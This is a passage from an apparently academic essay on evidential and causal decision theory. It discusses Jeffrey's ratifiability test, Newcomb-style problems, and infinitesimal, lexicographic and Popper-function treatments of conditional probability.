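| Two boxes | One box | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |

With this predictor, one-boxing is the only ratifiable decision.

The predictor needs very little foresight to bring this about. Suppose that she foresees a fraction s of the agent's slips and forecasts the decision in all other cases. Then

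V(two boxes given a decision to take one) = 991,000 − 980,000 × s

V(one box given a decision to take two) = 10,000 + 980,000 × s

The verdict reverses once s exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%, however rare slips are. An agent who slips once in a trillion choices would have to make a million-dollar decision based on what the predictor knows about that one choice. She could learn little about this from the predictor's record of success, since almost all of it would consist of cases in which decision and performance agreed.

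Bas van Fraassen put a version of this objection to Jeffrey, using the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who think alike must each confess or stay silent. In Sobel's figures, each serves four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Jeffrey had assumed that a slip by one prisoner is no evidence about whether the other will slip. A prisoner who has decided to confess then expects the other to confess too, so he expects to serve ten years instead of four if he slips into silence. Confessing is therefore ratifiable, and causalists also recommend it. Van Fraassen supposed instead that whatever stops one prisoner from confessing probably stops the other as well. A slip into silence is then evidence that both are silent, which means one year instead of four, and silence becomes the only ratifiable decision.

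Jeffrey still thought the prisoners should confess, so he took van Fraassen's case as a failure of his rule. In 1981 he had believed that ratifiability dealt with such problems, but in the 1983 book he wrote that it gives the right solutions in "many (alas! not all)" of them. Sobel suspects Jeffrey added the words in brackets just before the book went to press.

Sobel finds van Fraassen's case far-fetched, but he thinks its possibility is enough to refute the rule. Since a change of mind doesn't count as a slip, the slips would have to come from something like a stroke or a secretly administered drug, and it is hard to see why one prisoner would have a stroke only when the other does. According to Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), Eells and Elliott Sober went further in defending EDT by requiring the agent to believe that the direction of any slip is random with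 respect to the outcome she cares about. They said that if she thinks something will force her act into line with the outcome however she deliberates, she shouldn't regard herself as facing a problem for rational choice.

Armendt replies that this is true only in extreme cases, because slips can be correlated with the outcome without making the act inevitable. A prisoner who does what he decides 999 times in 1,000 plainly has a decision to make, even if his slips always coincide with the other prisoner's. Knowing his own beliefs and desires won't remove the correlation, because slips don't come from beliefs and desires.

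More recent defenders of Eells's idea have looked at deliberation instead of slips. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues that on an adequate model of deliberation, an evidentialist can break the correlation between her act and the prediction, and so agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. A predictor who foresees slips that the agent can't foresee has this advantage.

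### The popcorn problem

Sobel's main objection uses more plausible slips. Someone at the cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. She also believes the cinema flashes the word "POPCORN" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn to buy. She thinks she is suggestible, and she is almost certain that she will go to the lobby only if the signal makes her.

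Sobel gives no exact utilities, so the ones here are illustrative. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none. Staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. Her credence that there is popcorn is 2%, so a causalist values going at −9.6 and staying at −0.04, and tells her to stay.

Suppose she has decided to go, which makes her 99% confident that there is popcorn. Only something like an accident on the way could now stop her, and an accident would not be evidence about the vendor's stock. Going is worth 9.8 and staying −1.98, so the decision to go is ratifiable. Now suppose she has decided to stay. If she nevertheless finds herself walking to the lobby, the likely explanation is that the signal has overcome her decision, so she is again 99% confident that there is popcorn. Going is worth 9.8 and staying about 0, so the decision to stay isn't ratifiable.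 Under the rule, she should go, although she is nearly sure there is nothing to buy.

An evidentialist might accept this, since EDT without the ratifiability test also recommends going. Jeffrey could not accept it so easily, because he wanted to reach the causalist's answers by evidential means. The popcorn problem is also worse for him than van Fraassen's case in one respect, because the slips that cause the trouble have the same source as the correlation that defines the problem.

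### Several ratifiable acts, or none

Even if everyone agreed about slips, the test would not always leave exactly one act. Skyrms describes a Nice Demon who predicts which of two acts the agent will perform. He pays her 1 for a correctly predicted Act 1, 2 for a correctly predicted Act 2, and nothing if his prediction is wrong. The agent is certain that he is right. Whichever act she supposes she will perform, she would get nothing by switching, so both are ratifiable. EDT then recommends Act 2, because its evidential value is 2 and Act 1's is 1. But if her credence that the demon predicted Act 1 is 90%, the causal values are 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2, and CDT recommends Act 1. So EDT and CDT can disagree even when choosing among ratifiable acts.

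The disagreement also may not fade as she makes up her mind. The evidential values of Act 1 and Act 2 stay at 1 and 2 throughout her deliberation. Once she has settled on Act 1, the causal value of Act 2 is zero, even though its evidential value was 2 until then. Skyrms uses the example to prove that no coherent process of deliberation, in which the probabilities of states given acts change continuously, makes the two theories agree from every starting point.

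He also describes a Mean Demon, who punishes the agent for doing what he predicted. She loses 50 if she does Act 1 as predicted, 100 if she does Act 2 as predicted, and nothing if she does an act he didn't predict. Deciding on either act makes the other look better, so neither is ratifiable. She could try tossing a coin, but that won't help if the demon can foresee the toss or penalizes her for it. Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected utility.

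Andy Egan's examples, published in 2007 as objections to CDT, have the same structure. In the best known, which *Egan and Agents* quotes, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Paul thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, so according to CDT he should press it. According to EDT he shouldn't, because pressing would be strong evidence that he is about to kill himself. Most people's intuitions seem to favour EDT here.

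*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) works through a similar case of Egan's with numbers. Shooting at a tyrant is worth 10 if the agent hits him and −10 if she misses, and doing nothing is worth 0. She has a 30% chance of having a brain lesion. The lesion gives 70% of the people who have it the nerve to shoot, but it also makes their hands tremble, so they miss. Among people without the lesion, only 10% shoot, and those who do always hit. The probability that she has the lesion is therefore 75% given that she shoots and 12.5% given that she doesn't.

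| Credence used | Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 30% | 4 | Shoot |
| Given that she shoots | 75% | −5 | Refrain |
| Given that she refrains | 12.5% | 7.5 | Shoot |

Joyce concludes that neither act is ratifiable, using a causal definition. Jeffrey's own definition might give a different result, because ratifiability then depends on what she would learn if she had decided to refrain and then shot anyway. Shooting against her decision could well be a sign of trembling hands, and if it made the lesion at least 50% probable, refraining would be ratifiable.

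Egan's cases are awkward for a Jeffrey-style evidentialist. Plain EDT values shooting at −5 and refraining at 0, so it gives the answer Egan considers right. But if the evidentialist adds a strict ratifiability test, she may have no permissible act left. She can drop the test when no act passes it, but then she must explain why an act she would regret is acceptable here and not in Newcomb's problem.

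Joyce defends CDT by arguing that the agent should not act on her first evaluation. If she favours shooting, that is evidence that she has the lesion, and she should take it into account before she acts. She should keep revising her evaluation in this way until she gives the lesion a probability of one half. Shooting and refraining then have equal value, and she may do either. Egan disagrees and thinks that only refraining is rational.

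Armendt doubts that ratifiability is a requirement of rationality at all. He discusses a problem with three options, in which an accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C:

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast not-C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable, since someone who decides on A would then prefer B, and someone who decides on C would then prefer A. Eells and William Harper hold that B is therefore the right choice. Armendt answers that if the agent starts out more than 50% confident that the predictor forecast C, she should take A, which then has the highest causal expected utility. Evidentialists have a different reason to object, because by their standard C is worth nearly 4 and B only about 3.

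### Jeffrey's later views

Jeffrey recast ratifiability in papers of 1988 and 1993, but still believed that Newcomb's problem was a decision problem and that taking both boxes was right. In *Decision* he gave up the first belief, arguing that Newcomb problems are ill posed as decision problems because they give the agent too much information.

In an ordinary decision problem, the agent knows how probable each state is given each act, and these probabilities stay fixed while she makes up her mind. A Newcomb problem also fixes how probable each act is given each state. Together the two sets of figures determine how probable the acts themselves are:

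P(one box) / P(two boxes) = [P(one box given forecast of one) × P(forecast of one given two boxes)] / [P(two boxes given forecast of one) × P(forecast of one given one box)]

Suppose the forecast is 99% reliable in both directions, so that 99% of one-boxers were forecast to take one box and 99% of those forecast to take one box do so. The right-hand side is then (0.99 × 0.01)/(0.01 × 0.99) = 1, and the agent must be 50% confident that she will take one box. But deciding means becoming nearly certain of one act, and she can't do that unless at least one of these figures changes.

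Jeffrey's more realistic example is a smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking doesn't cause cancer. With the bad form of the gene, she has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke, and with the good form a 50% chance. Before she knows which form she has, quitting is better news than continuing by 1.8 units of utility. If she learned which form she had, continuing would be better by 4.2 or 4.96. Jeffrey says that such a smoker is trying to discover how her mind is already made up, more than she is making it up. Her genes commit her to odds of 9 to 1 or 1 to 1, so she can't firmly choose either to quit or to continue.

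He kept to this position in his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), arguing that people in Newcomb problems know too much about how their acts are correlated with the world to see those acts as causes of what happens. If he is right, an evidentialist no longer needs ratifiability to get the causalist's answer, and the question of what happens after a slip doesn't arise. Joyce disagrees, arguing that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it that she creates new evidence about her act in making up her mind. This evidence can outweigh any correlation she knew of beforehand, so in Joyce's view Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to EDT.

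## Infinitesimal probabilities and the values they give

Jeffrey's test and the simpler appeal to trembles both require the agent to have some chance of not doing what she decides. But the size of this chance usually made no difference, because it cancelled when we divided. So we could make it smaller than every positive real number, but still not zero. The agent would then be virtually certain of what she will do, and the ratio formula would still have a nonzero denominator.

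### Building infinitesimals from real numbers

A positive infinitesimal is a number above zero but below 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number fits this description. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, describes how Leibniz relied on infinitesimals in his version of calculus, although mathematicians long believed the idea was inconsistent. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed that it is consistent by extending the real numbers to the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals and infinite numbers and obey the ordinary rules of algebra.

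One way to construct the hyperreals is to treat infinite sequences of real numbers as numbers. In the examples from Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite*, a constant sequence such as 5, 5, 5, ... stands for an ordinary real number, the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... is an infinite number, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... is an infinitesimal, which we can call ε. We add and multiply sequences term by term. The infinitesimal ε is less than 1/1000 because every term after the thousandth is, and the same reasoning works for any other positive real number.

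Sequences alone don't quite behave like numbers, as Wenmackers (2012), in *Hyperreals and Their Applications*, shows with this product:

(0, 1, 1, 1, ...) × (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) = (0, 0, 0, 0, ...)

Neither factor is the zero sequence, but their product is, which can't happen in a system where we can divide by anything except zero. If we ignore differences at finitely many positions, the first factor is 1 and the second is 0. But this doesn't help with the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which also multiply to zero, because each differs from both 0 and 1 at infinitely many positions. Mathematicians therefore use a free ultrafilter, a rule that sorts all sets of positions into large and negligible ones. It counts every finite set as negligible, and exactly one of any set and its complement as large. Two sequences are the same hyperreal if they agree on a large set of positions.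 One of the two alternating sequences then equals 1 and the other equals 0, and the choice of ultrafilter determines which.

A smaller number system is enough for problems with finitely many outcomes. Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, uses one that contains only ratios of polynomials in ε with real coefficients. A polynomial is positive if the coefficient of its lowest power of ε is positive. For example, 3ε − 1000ε² is positive, because ε² is infinitely smaller than ε and so 1000ε² is less than 3ε.

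Every finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. The standard part of 5 − 7ε is 5, and the standard part of ε is 0. To calculate a conditional probability, we have to divide before taking standard parts. The ratio ε/(2ε) is 1/2, but if we first replace ε and 2ε with their standard parts, we get 0/0 again.

### Regularity

Philosophers became interested in infinitesimal credences mainly because of a principle called regularity. In Easwaran's version, from *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014), a rational agent gives credence zero only to propositions that are true in none of the possibilities she leaves open. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both appealed to infinitesimals to defend the principle in 1980.

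Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, wanted it to make sense to condition on any proposition that is true in at least one possible world. He kept the ratio formula, so he had to give every such proposition a positive credence, a requirement called regularity. He anticipated the objection that there are too many possible worlds for this, and answered that this is a problem only if credences must be real numbers. He also thought regularity was a condition of being reasonable. Someone who starts with credence zero in a proposition, and learns by conditionalizing, "would stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence. Skyrms added an argument about betting. If an agent's credence in a proposition is zero, she should consider it fair to give away a ticket that pays the holder $1 if the proposition is true. If she also thinks the proposition might be true, she has accepted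 a bet that she could lose but not win.

Easwaran rejects these arguments. He points out that infinitesimals don't prevent stubbornness, because an agent with an infinitesimal credence in a proposition can come to believe it only by learning something else she thought infinitely improbable. In the ticket case, a bet with an expected value of zero leaves the agent with a tie, which she can break by noticing that she could only lose. Lewis's first reason was the need to condition on whatever one might learn. Easwaran accepts this need, but thinks other accounts of conditional probability meet it.

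Even if regularity is correct, it gives every available act a positive probability only in some cases. It does so when there are too many options, as with the button that the agent can press at any instant. If each instant has probability ε, then given that she presses at one of two instants, the probability that she presses at the first is ε/2ε = 1/2. But Lewis requires regularity only of an agent's initial credences, before she has any evidence. An agent who conditionalizes on an infallible predictor's announced forecast will still give the other act probability zero. Similarly, a program that has deduced what it will do has ruled out its other acts, so regularity lets it give them probability zero. To use infinitesimals in these cases, we have to suppose that the agent stops just short of certainty.

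### The two bills again

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem expects to take the $5, but gives probability ε to taking the $10. The ratio formula then gives

V($10) = 10ε/ε = 10

V($5) = 5(1 − ε)/(1 − ε) = 5

She therefore takes the $10, so the bad solution fails. Ordinary trembles also rule it out, but they cost her more than an infinitesimal amount on average. If she expects to take the $10 and gives taking the $5 an infinitesimal probability ε, her expected payoff is 10 − 5ε dollars, which is infinitely close to $10.

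Infinitesimals also avoid the danger of exploration. In the Scary Door problem, if the agent opens each red door with probability ε, its chance of having opened at least one after n doors is at most nε, which is infinitesimal for any whole number n. So the agent can assign a value to opening a red door without appreciable risk.

In Newcomb's problem the values depend on how the agent divides the infinitesimal probability. Suppose she is all but certain that she will take one box, and the predictor is 99% accurate. An evidentialist would give her these credences:

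| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.99(1 − ε) | 0.01(1 − ε) |
| Takes two boxes | 0.01ε | 0.99ε |

The probability of the million given two boxes is 0.01ε/ε = 0.01, so two boxes are worth $11,000 and one box is worth $990,000. Exchanging the two entries in the bottom row raises that probability to 0.99, so two boxes are worth $991,000 and the agent prefers them to one. Yet the exchange changes no credence in the table by more than an infinitesimal, and the standard parts remain 0.99, 0.01, 0 and 0. Adding infinitesimals therefore preserves EDT's advice only if someone chooses the right ones.

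### When one infinitesimal is infinitely smaller than another

The choice matters even more if the agent might take the better act for any of several reasons. In the earlier illustration based on Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic rays, taking the $10 had an expected value of 10 − 100 × b/(a + b) dollars, where a is the chance of a harmless slip and b is the chance of a malfunction that costs $100. The figures below show this value when both chances are infinitesimal.

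Suppose first that slips have probability ε and malfunctions ε². Malfunctions then make up ε²/(ε + ε²) = ε/(1 + ε) of the cases, which is an infinitesimal share, and

V($10) = 10 − 100ε/(1 + ε)

The standard part of this is 10. If slips have probability ε² and malfunctions ε, the malfunctions' share is 1/(1 + ε), which is infinitely close to 1, so the standard part of V($10) is −90. If the two probabilities are of the same order, the value can fall anywhere between −90 and 10.

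| Chance of a slip | Chance of a malfunction | V($10), to the nearest real number |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | $10 |
| 99ε | ε | $9 |
| 19ε | ε | $5 |
| ε | ε | −$40 |
| ε² | ε | −$90 |

In every row the agent is infinitely close to certain that she will take the $5. Replacing ε by ε² throughout would leave the last column unchanged, so the values depend only on the relative sizes of the infinitesimals.

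### Lexicographic probabilities

Lexicographic probabilities make this dependence easier to see. The agent has an ordered list of ordinary probability functions instead of a single function with infinitesimal values. To condition on an event, she finds the first function on the list that gives it a positive probability and applies the ratio formula to that function. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed the modern version in 1991.

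In the example of the two bills, suppose the first function gives probability 1 to taking the $5, the second to taking the $10 through a slip, and the third to taking the $10 through a malfunction. Conditional on taking the $10, the first function gives 0/0, so the agent uses the second, and taking the $10 is worth $10. If the second and third functions are swapped, taking the $10 is worth −$90. Halpern explains in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that a list of two functions corresponds roughly to the first plus ε times the second.

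Later functions can also break ties. In Halpern's example, the first function gives two states probability 1/2 each, and the second gives all its probability to state one. The agent prefers a bet that pays 1 in state one to a bet that pays 1 in state two, but she switches if the bet on state two pays even slightly more than 1. Brickhill and Horsten (2016) note in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* that one may consider such fine distinctions uncalled for. In the five-and-ten problem, though, only the later functions give the rejected act a value, so rearranging them can change that value by $100.

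### Hammond's four representations

Hammond came to infinitesimals from game theory, where players also have to reason about acts they expect nobody to perform. He illustrates this with a game in which two players always receive the same payoff. The first player can either stop the game, which gives each of them 1, or pass the move to the second, who then chooses whether each gets 2 or 0.

Suppose the second player plans to choose 0, and the first player therefore stops. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing plans alone. The first player would get 0 by passing, and the second player loses nothing by planning to choose 0 because she never has to carry out her plan. But the equilibrium is absurd, since she would choose 2 if she got the chance. To see that passing is better, the first player needs the probability of each reply given that he passes, and in this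 equilibrium he passes with probability zero. If he instead passes with probability ε, planning to choose 0 rather than 2 lowers the second player's expected payoff by 2ε. Since this loss is greater than zero, she changes her plan, and he should pass.

Hammond had earlier suggested that a single decision maker could delete any branch of her decision tree that chance will reach with probability zero, and think about it only if she got there. He points out that this doesn't work in games, because the first player's choice depends on what would happen on the deleted branch. It also doesn't work for an evidentialist if the branch is one of her own acts, because she has to compare that act with the others before she can delete it.

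Hammond shows that four ways of extending probability are equivalent when there are finitely many outcomes. In the example of the bills, the outcomes are taking the $5, slipping and malfunctioning. Here is how each version expresses the claim that a slip is infinitely more probable than a malfunction:

| Representation | Slips and malfunctions |
|---|---|
| A conditional probability for every pair of events, if the condition is possible | P(slip given slip or malfunction) = 1 |
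| An ordered list of probability functions, with each outcome on only one of them | Slip second, malfunction third |
| The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for every pair of outcomes | The logarithm for slip against malfunction is plus infinity |
| Infinitesimal probabilities of a restricted kind | ε/(1 + ε + ε²) for a slip, ε²/(1 + ε + ε²) for a malfunction |

Because these are equivalent, an agent who doesn't know whether slips or malfunctions should come first can't find out by switching from one to another. (With infinitely many outcomes the picture is more complicated. Halpern shows that infinitesimals are then more general than lexicographic lists.)

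Hammond concludes that none of the four representations is rich enough, because they leave some conditional probabilities undetermined when events are independent. Suppose two players each have one expected act and one unexpected act, and their choices are independent. All four representations can express that each unexpected act is infinitely improbable. But if exactly one player does something unexpected, the probability that it was the first player could be anything from 0 to 1. With unrestricted infinitesimals, we can multiply the players' probabilities. If the first player's unexpected act has probability ε and the second's has probability ε², then both occur with probability ε³, and if only one occurs, it is almost certainly the first player's.

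This matters for van Fraassen's objection to Jeffrey, in which a prisoner who has decided to confess considers what would happen if he slipped and stayed silent. If each prisoner slips independently with probability ε, both slip with probability ε². Given that this prisoner slips, the other slips with probability ε²/ε = ε, so he expects to serve almost exactly ten years instead of the four he would serve by confessing. Van Fraassen supposed that the slips have a common cause. We could represent this by assigning probability ε to both prisoners slipping and ε² to this prisoner slipping alone. If he slips, he then expects to serve almost exactly one year. Jeffrey and van Fraassen could therefore agree that slips are infinitely rare but disagree about which decision is ratifiable.

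### What could justify an ordering

The agent's record of errors can't establish the ordering, because it gives real frequencies, and the ratio of two positive real numbers is never infinite. If slips are a thousand times as common as malfunctions, a sufficiently costly malfunction still matters. For example, if a malfunction costs a billion dollars instead of $100, the $10 is worth about −$999,000. If we had instead put slips at ε and malfunctions at ε², the $10 would still be worth $10 to the nearest real number, whatever the finite cost of a malfunction. A good safety record therefore doesn't support the claim that malfunctions are infinitely less probable than slips, which is much stronger than the claim that they are very much less probable.

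Game theorists sometimes rank mistakes by how much the player loses from them. In Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978), which Hammond represents with higher powers of ε, players are far less likely to make a worse mistake. This makes sense if people take more care when more is at stake. Applied to the bills, it would make malfunctions far less likely than slips and give the $10 its proper value. But taking care doesn't stop cosmic rays. And Myerson's rule ranks a player's acts, whereas we would be using it to rank ways of performing the same act. It would be wishful thinking to do this in Newcomb's problem, where taking two boxes with the million inside would become infinitely more probable than taking two boxes with the opaque one empty, simply because it pays more.

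Halpern describes a more promising rationale. The agent has a series of hypotheses about how the world works. She relies on the first until she observes something it gave probability zero, then relies on the second, and so on. The ordering represents what she would conclude if she found that she had taken the $10. This suits EDT, which is concerned with what an act would be evidence for. But the ordering may not give the answer we want. A clumsy person who found the $10 in her hand would assume that she had slipped. The designers of a very reliable machine might well assume that it had broken, and if the machine's next hypothesis is also that it has broken, it will value the $10 at −$90 and take the $5.

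A defender of the device could add the hypothesis that the agent takes the $10 because sound deliberation favours it, and rank this hypothesis ahead of any malfunction. Taking the $10 then has a value of $10. But if the defender's only reason for this ranking is that it gives the right answer, she has only used the device to encode a verdict she reached in some other way.

The ranking also affects other decisions, so the designer can't choose it freely for each problem. Suppose that after taking the $10, the agent can pay for a repair that would save it $100 if it has malfunctioned. If it ranks malfunctions behind sound deliberation, it expects to save only an infinitesimal amount and won't pay a cent. Soares and Fallenstein's agent would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. A designer who thinks the agent should pay for the repair must also accept the low value for taking the $10.

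In Newcomb's problem, the agent has independent grounds for her choice of infinitesimals. She knows that the predictor was right for 99% of the people who took two boxes. If she thinks she is relevantly like them, she should divide her probability of taking two boxes, ε, into 0.99ε for the predictor being right and 0.01ε for the predictor being wrong. The infinitesimals add nothing to her evidence, but they let her keep using the 99% figure after she has become all but certain that she will take one box.

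## Conditional probability taken as basic

The agent could more simply start with the 99% figure, as a conditional probability that doesn't have to come from a ratio. She would then have to stop treating the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability, which Hájek thinks we should do anyway.

### Hájek's case against the ratio formula

Hájek treats the ratio formula as an analysis of conditional probability, so it could be wrong. People judged how likely one thing was given another long before anyone wrote down the ratio, and philosophers still rely on this ordinary notion when they discuss evidence, learning and choice. He compares the formula with the rule in formal logic that a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. Logicians can define a symbol that way, but their definition doesn't settle how the English word "if" works.

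His next premise is that some conditional probabilities have definite values even when the ratio is undefined. He thinks it self-evident that any possible proposition has probability 1 given itself, even if its own probability is zero. For another example, suppose someone picks a point uniformly at random from the Earth's surface. Given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is zero. Hájek's dart, which lands on either 1/4 or 3/4, is a similar case.

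Sometimes the unconditional probabilities are missing altogether. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2, even if we have no idea who Joe is or whether he will toss anything. (Some philosophers think a deliberating agent similarly has no credences about her own acts, in which case Jeffrey's formula can't use ratios either.)

Hájek also argues that we can't avoid such cases. He proves that any probability assignment over a rich enough set of possibilities gives uncountably many propositions a probability that is zero, infinitesimal, vague or missing. A defender of the ratio formula could appeal to regularity, which forbids giving probability zero to anything possible, but then anyone who learned by conditionalizing would be irrational, and so would an omniscient being. Hájek rejects infinitesimals because he thinks nobody can specify one. A defender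 could also surround the equator with thinner and thinner strips and take the limit of the ratios. The limit is 1/2 if each strip has a constant width, but higher if each strip is wider in the west, so we need an independent reason for choosing the even strips.

He concludes that the ratio formula is only a constraint on conditional probability. If both unconditional probabilities exist and the condition has a probability above zero, the conditional probability must equal their ratio. Otherwise the formula does not constrain it. Since the unconditional probability of X is its probability given a necessary truth, he proposes to take conditional probability as basic and derive unconditional probability from it.

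Some of these examples help an evidentialist more than others. The fact that a proposition is certain given itself implies only that if she takes two boxes, she takes two boxes, but she needs to know what the opaque box would then contain. The coin is a better model because its conditional probability comes from what we know about coins and doesn't depend on any opinion about Joe.

### Popper functions

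The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, among others, gave axioms for conditional probability as a basic notion. A Popper function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to a pair of propositions, the second of which is the condition. The main axioms, which Halpern traces to Rényi, are these:

1. A condition is certain given itself: P(B given B) = 1.
2. Probabilities of incompatible propositions add up: if X and Y can't both be true, P(X or Y given B) = P(X given B) + P(Y given B).
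3. The multiplication rule: P(X and Y given B) = P(X given Y and B) × P(Y given B).

For example, suppose someone draws a face card from an ordinary pack. Half the face cards are red, and a third of the red ones are queens, so the probability of a red queen is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

If B is necessarily true, we can leave it out, and the multiplication rule becomes P(X and Y) = P(X given Y) × P(Y). If P(Y) is above zero, we can divide by it to recover the ratio formula. If P(Y) is zero, the rule reduces to 0 = P(X given Y) × 0, which is true for any value of P(X given Y).

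The multiplication rule constrains conditional probabilities when one condition includes another. Halpern describes four possibilities, w1 to w4, and a conditional probability function that accepts only pairs of them as conditions. Under this function, w3 is twice as probable as w1, w4 is as probable as w3, w2 is twice as probable as w4, and w1 is as probable as w2. Together, these comparisons imply that w1 is four times as probable as itself. The axioms allow this when the function accepts only pairs, but the multiplication rule excludes it if the function must also accept all four possibilities together as a condition.

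Decision theory needs one more requirement. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, points out that Popper's own axioms allow a consistent condition of probability zero to be "abnormal", meaning that every proposition has probability 1 given it. Suppose taking the $10 were abnormal, and the possible gains were $5 and $10. The agent would be certain of both gains, and V($10) would be 1 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 15, which is more than she could possibly get. Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's axioms prevent this by requiring an ordinary probability function for every consistent condition. An evidentialist needs this at least for her acts. (If an agent can prove that she won't perform an act, the condition may be inconsistent, and the requirement doesn't apply.)

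Makinson compares this with two ways of changing beliefs. In expansion, we add a new belief and keep all the old ones, even if they contradict it. In revision, we first give up whatever conflicts with the new belief. An agent who is certain that she will take the $5 needs revision to consider taking the $10. If she updates on "I will take the $5" by adding it to every condition, the condition "I take the $10" becomes "I take the $10 and I take the $5", which is impossible. She must instead keep her earlier probabilities conditional on taking the $10, even though she is now certain that she won't take it.

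### The two bills with a Popper function

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain that she will take the $5, and thinks she would gain either $10 or nothing by taking the $10 bill. Let x be her probability of gaining $10 given that she takes the $10. Then V($10) is 10x, which is defined even though she gives the act probability zero. The multiplication rule requires her credence in "takes the $10 and gains $10" to be x × 0, which is zero for every x.

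| P(gains $10 given takes $10) | V($10) | V($5) | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | $10 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 5 | $10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | either |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | $5 |

The axioms allow every row. In the last two she takes the $5, as she expected, so the axioms don't rule out the bad solution. The first two rows are again unavailable to an agent who knows her own program.

The axioms require only that the probabilities conditional on each act be coherent. This constrains her opinions about a single act. For example, if she thinks slips and malfunctions are equally likely given that she takes the $10, V($10) must again be −40. But the axioms don't connect the probabilities conditional on taking one bill with those conditional on taking the other, because the two acts are incompatible.

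A defender can reply that this is not unusual, since the ordinary axioms of probability don't determine how likely a coin is to land heads either. But someone with a wrong opinion about a coin can find out by tossing it, whereas an agent who always takes the $5 never tests her opinion about the $10. Popper functions do have an advantage over infinitesimals, because they let the agent give the act a probability of exactly zero and require no new numbers. In Newcomb's problem, she can be certain that she will take one box and still give the million a probability of 0.01 given that she takes both.

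The axioms would equally allow her to set that probability at 0.99, the causalist's figure. This neutrality suits Joyce, who uses such functions in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) to represent conditional belief, calling them Rényi-Popper measures. As *Confession of a causal decision theorist* explains, Joyce's book gives a general decision theory with both EDT and CDT as special cases. An agent evaluates an act by its expected value under the probabilities that result from supposing the act, and EDT and CDT differ only in the kind of supposing they use. In either case, the supposed act must have probability 1. Joyce thinks Jeffrey was right about the form a theory of value should take, but that evidentialists are wrong about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate her acts.

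### Translating between Popper functions and infinitesimals

Vann McGee showed in 1994 that we can translate between Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities. Let Q be a probability function with infinitesimal values that gives every possible proposition a positive probability. We get a Popper function from it by dividing first and then taking the standard part:

P(X given Y) = standard part of Q(X and Y) / Q(Y)

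Conversely, every Popper function comes from some Q of this kind. Brickhill and Horsten (2018) prove a related result in *Triangulating Non-Archimedean Probability*. In the example of the bills, suppose Q gives probability ε to taking the $10 and 0.7ε to taking it and gaining $10. The ratio 0.7ε/ε is 0.7, as in the second row of the table.

Infinitesimal probabilities contain more information than Popper functions. For this reason, Halpern generalizes McGee's theorem but interprets it quite differently. The Popper function would be the same if Q had given taking the $10 a probability of 2ε, and taking it and gaining $10 a probability of 1.4ε. A Popper function also can't break the tie in Halpern's example of the two bets, because it would have to give each state a probability of exactly 1/2. The extra information can affect the choice between the bills only if their values are tied.

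Hammond's correspondence between conditional probabilities and lexicographic lists holds when there are finitely many possibilities, but Halpern shows that it can fail when there are infinitely many. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random, with no bias. A Popper function can make all the members of any finite set equally likely, and an infinitesimal function can give each number probability ε. But no list can make all the numbers equally likely. The first function on the list to give any number a positive probability would have to give every number the same probability. If that were 1/1000, for example, 1,001 numbers would have a total probability above 1.

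In another of Halpern's examples, each number is infinitely more probable than any smaller one. A list would have to put the function for 2 before the function for 1, the function for 3 before that, and so on, so it would have no first function. Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that the correspondence holds again if probabilities also add up over infinite sequences of incompatible propositions. These difficulties don't arise for an agent choosing between two bills with a few possible payoffs.

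### Probability relative to a partition

Andrey Kolmogorov, whose axioms of 1933 made the ratio formula standard, knew that it gives no answer when the condition has probability zero. His solution was to make conditional probability relative to a partition, which is a set of alternatives exactly one of which is true. We assign X a probability given each alternative in the partition, and require these to average out correctly. For every collection G of alternatives,

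P(X and G) = the integral over G of P(X given the true alternative)

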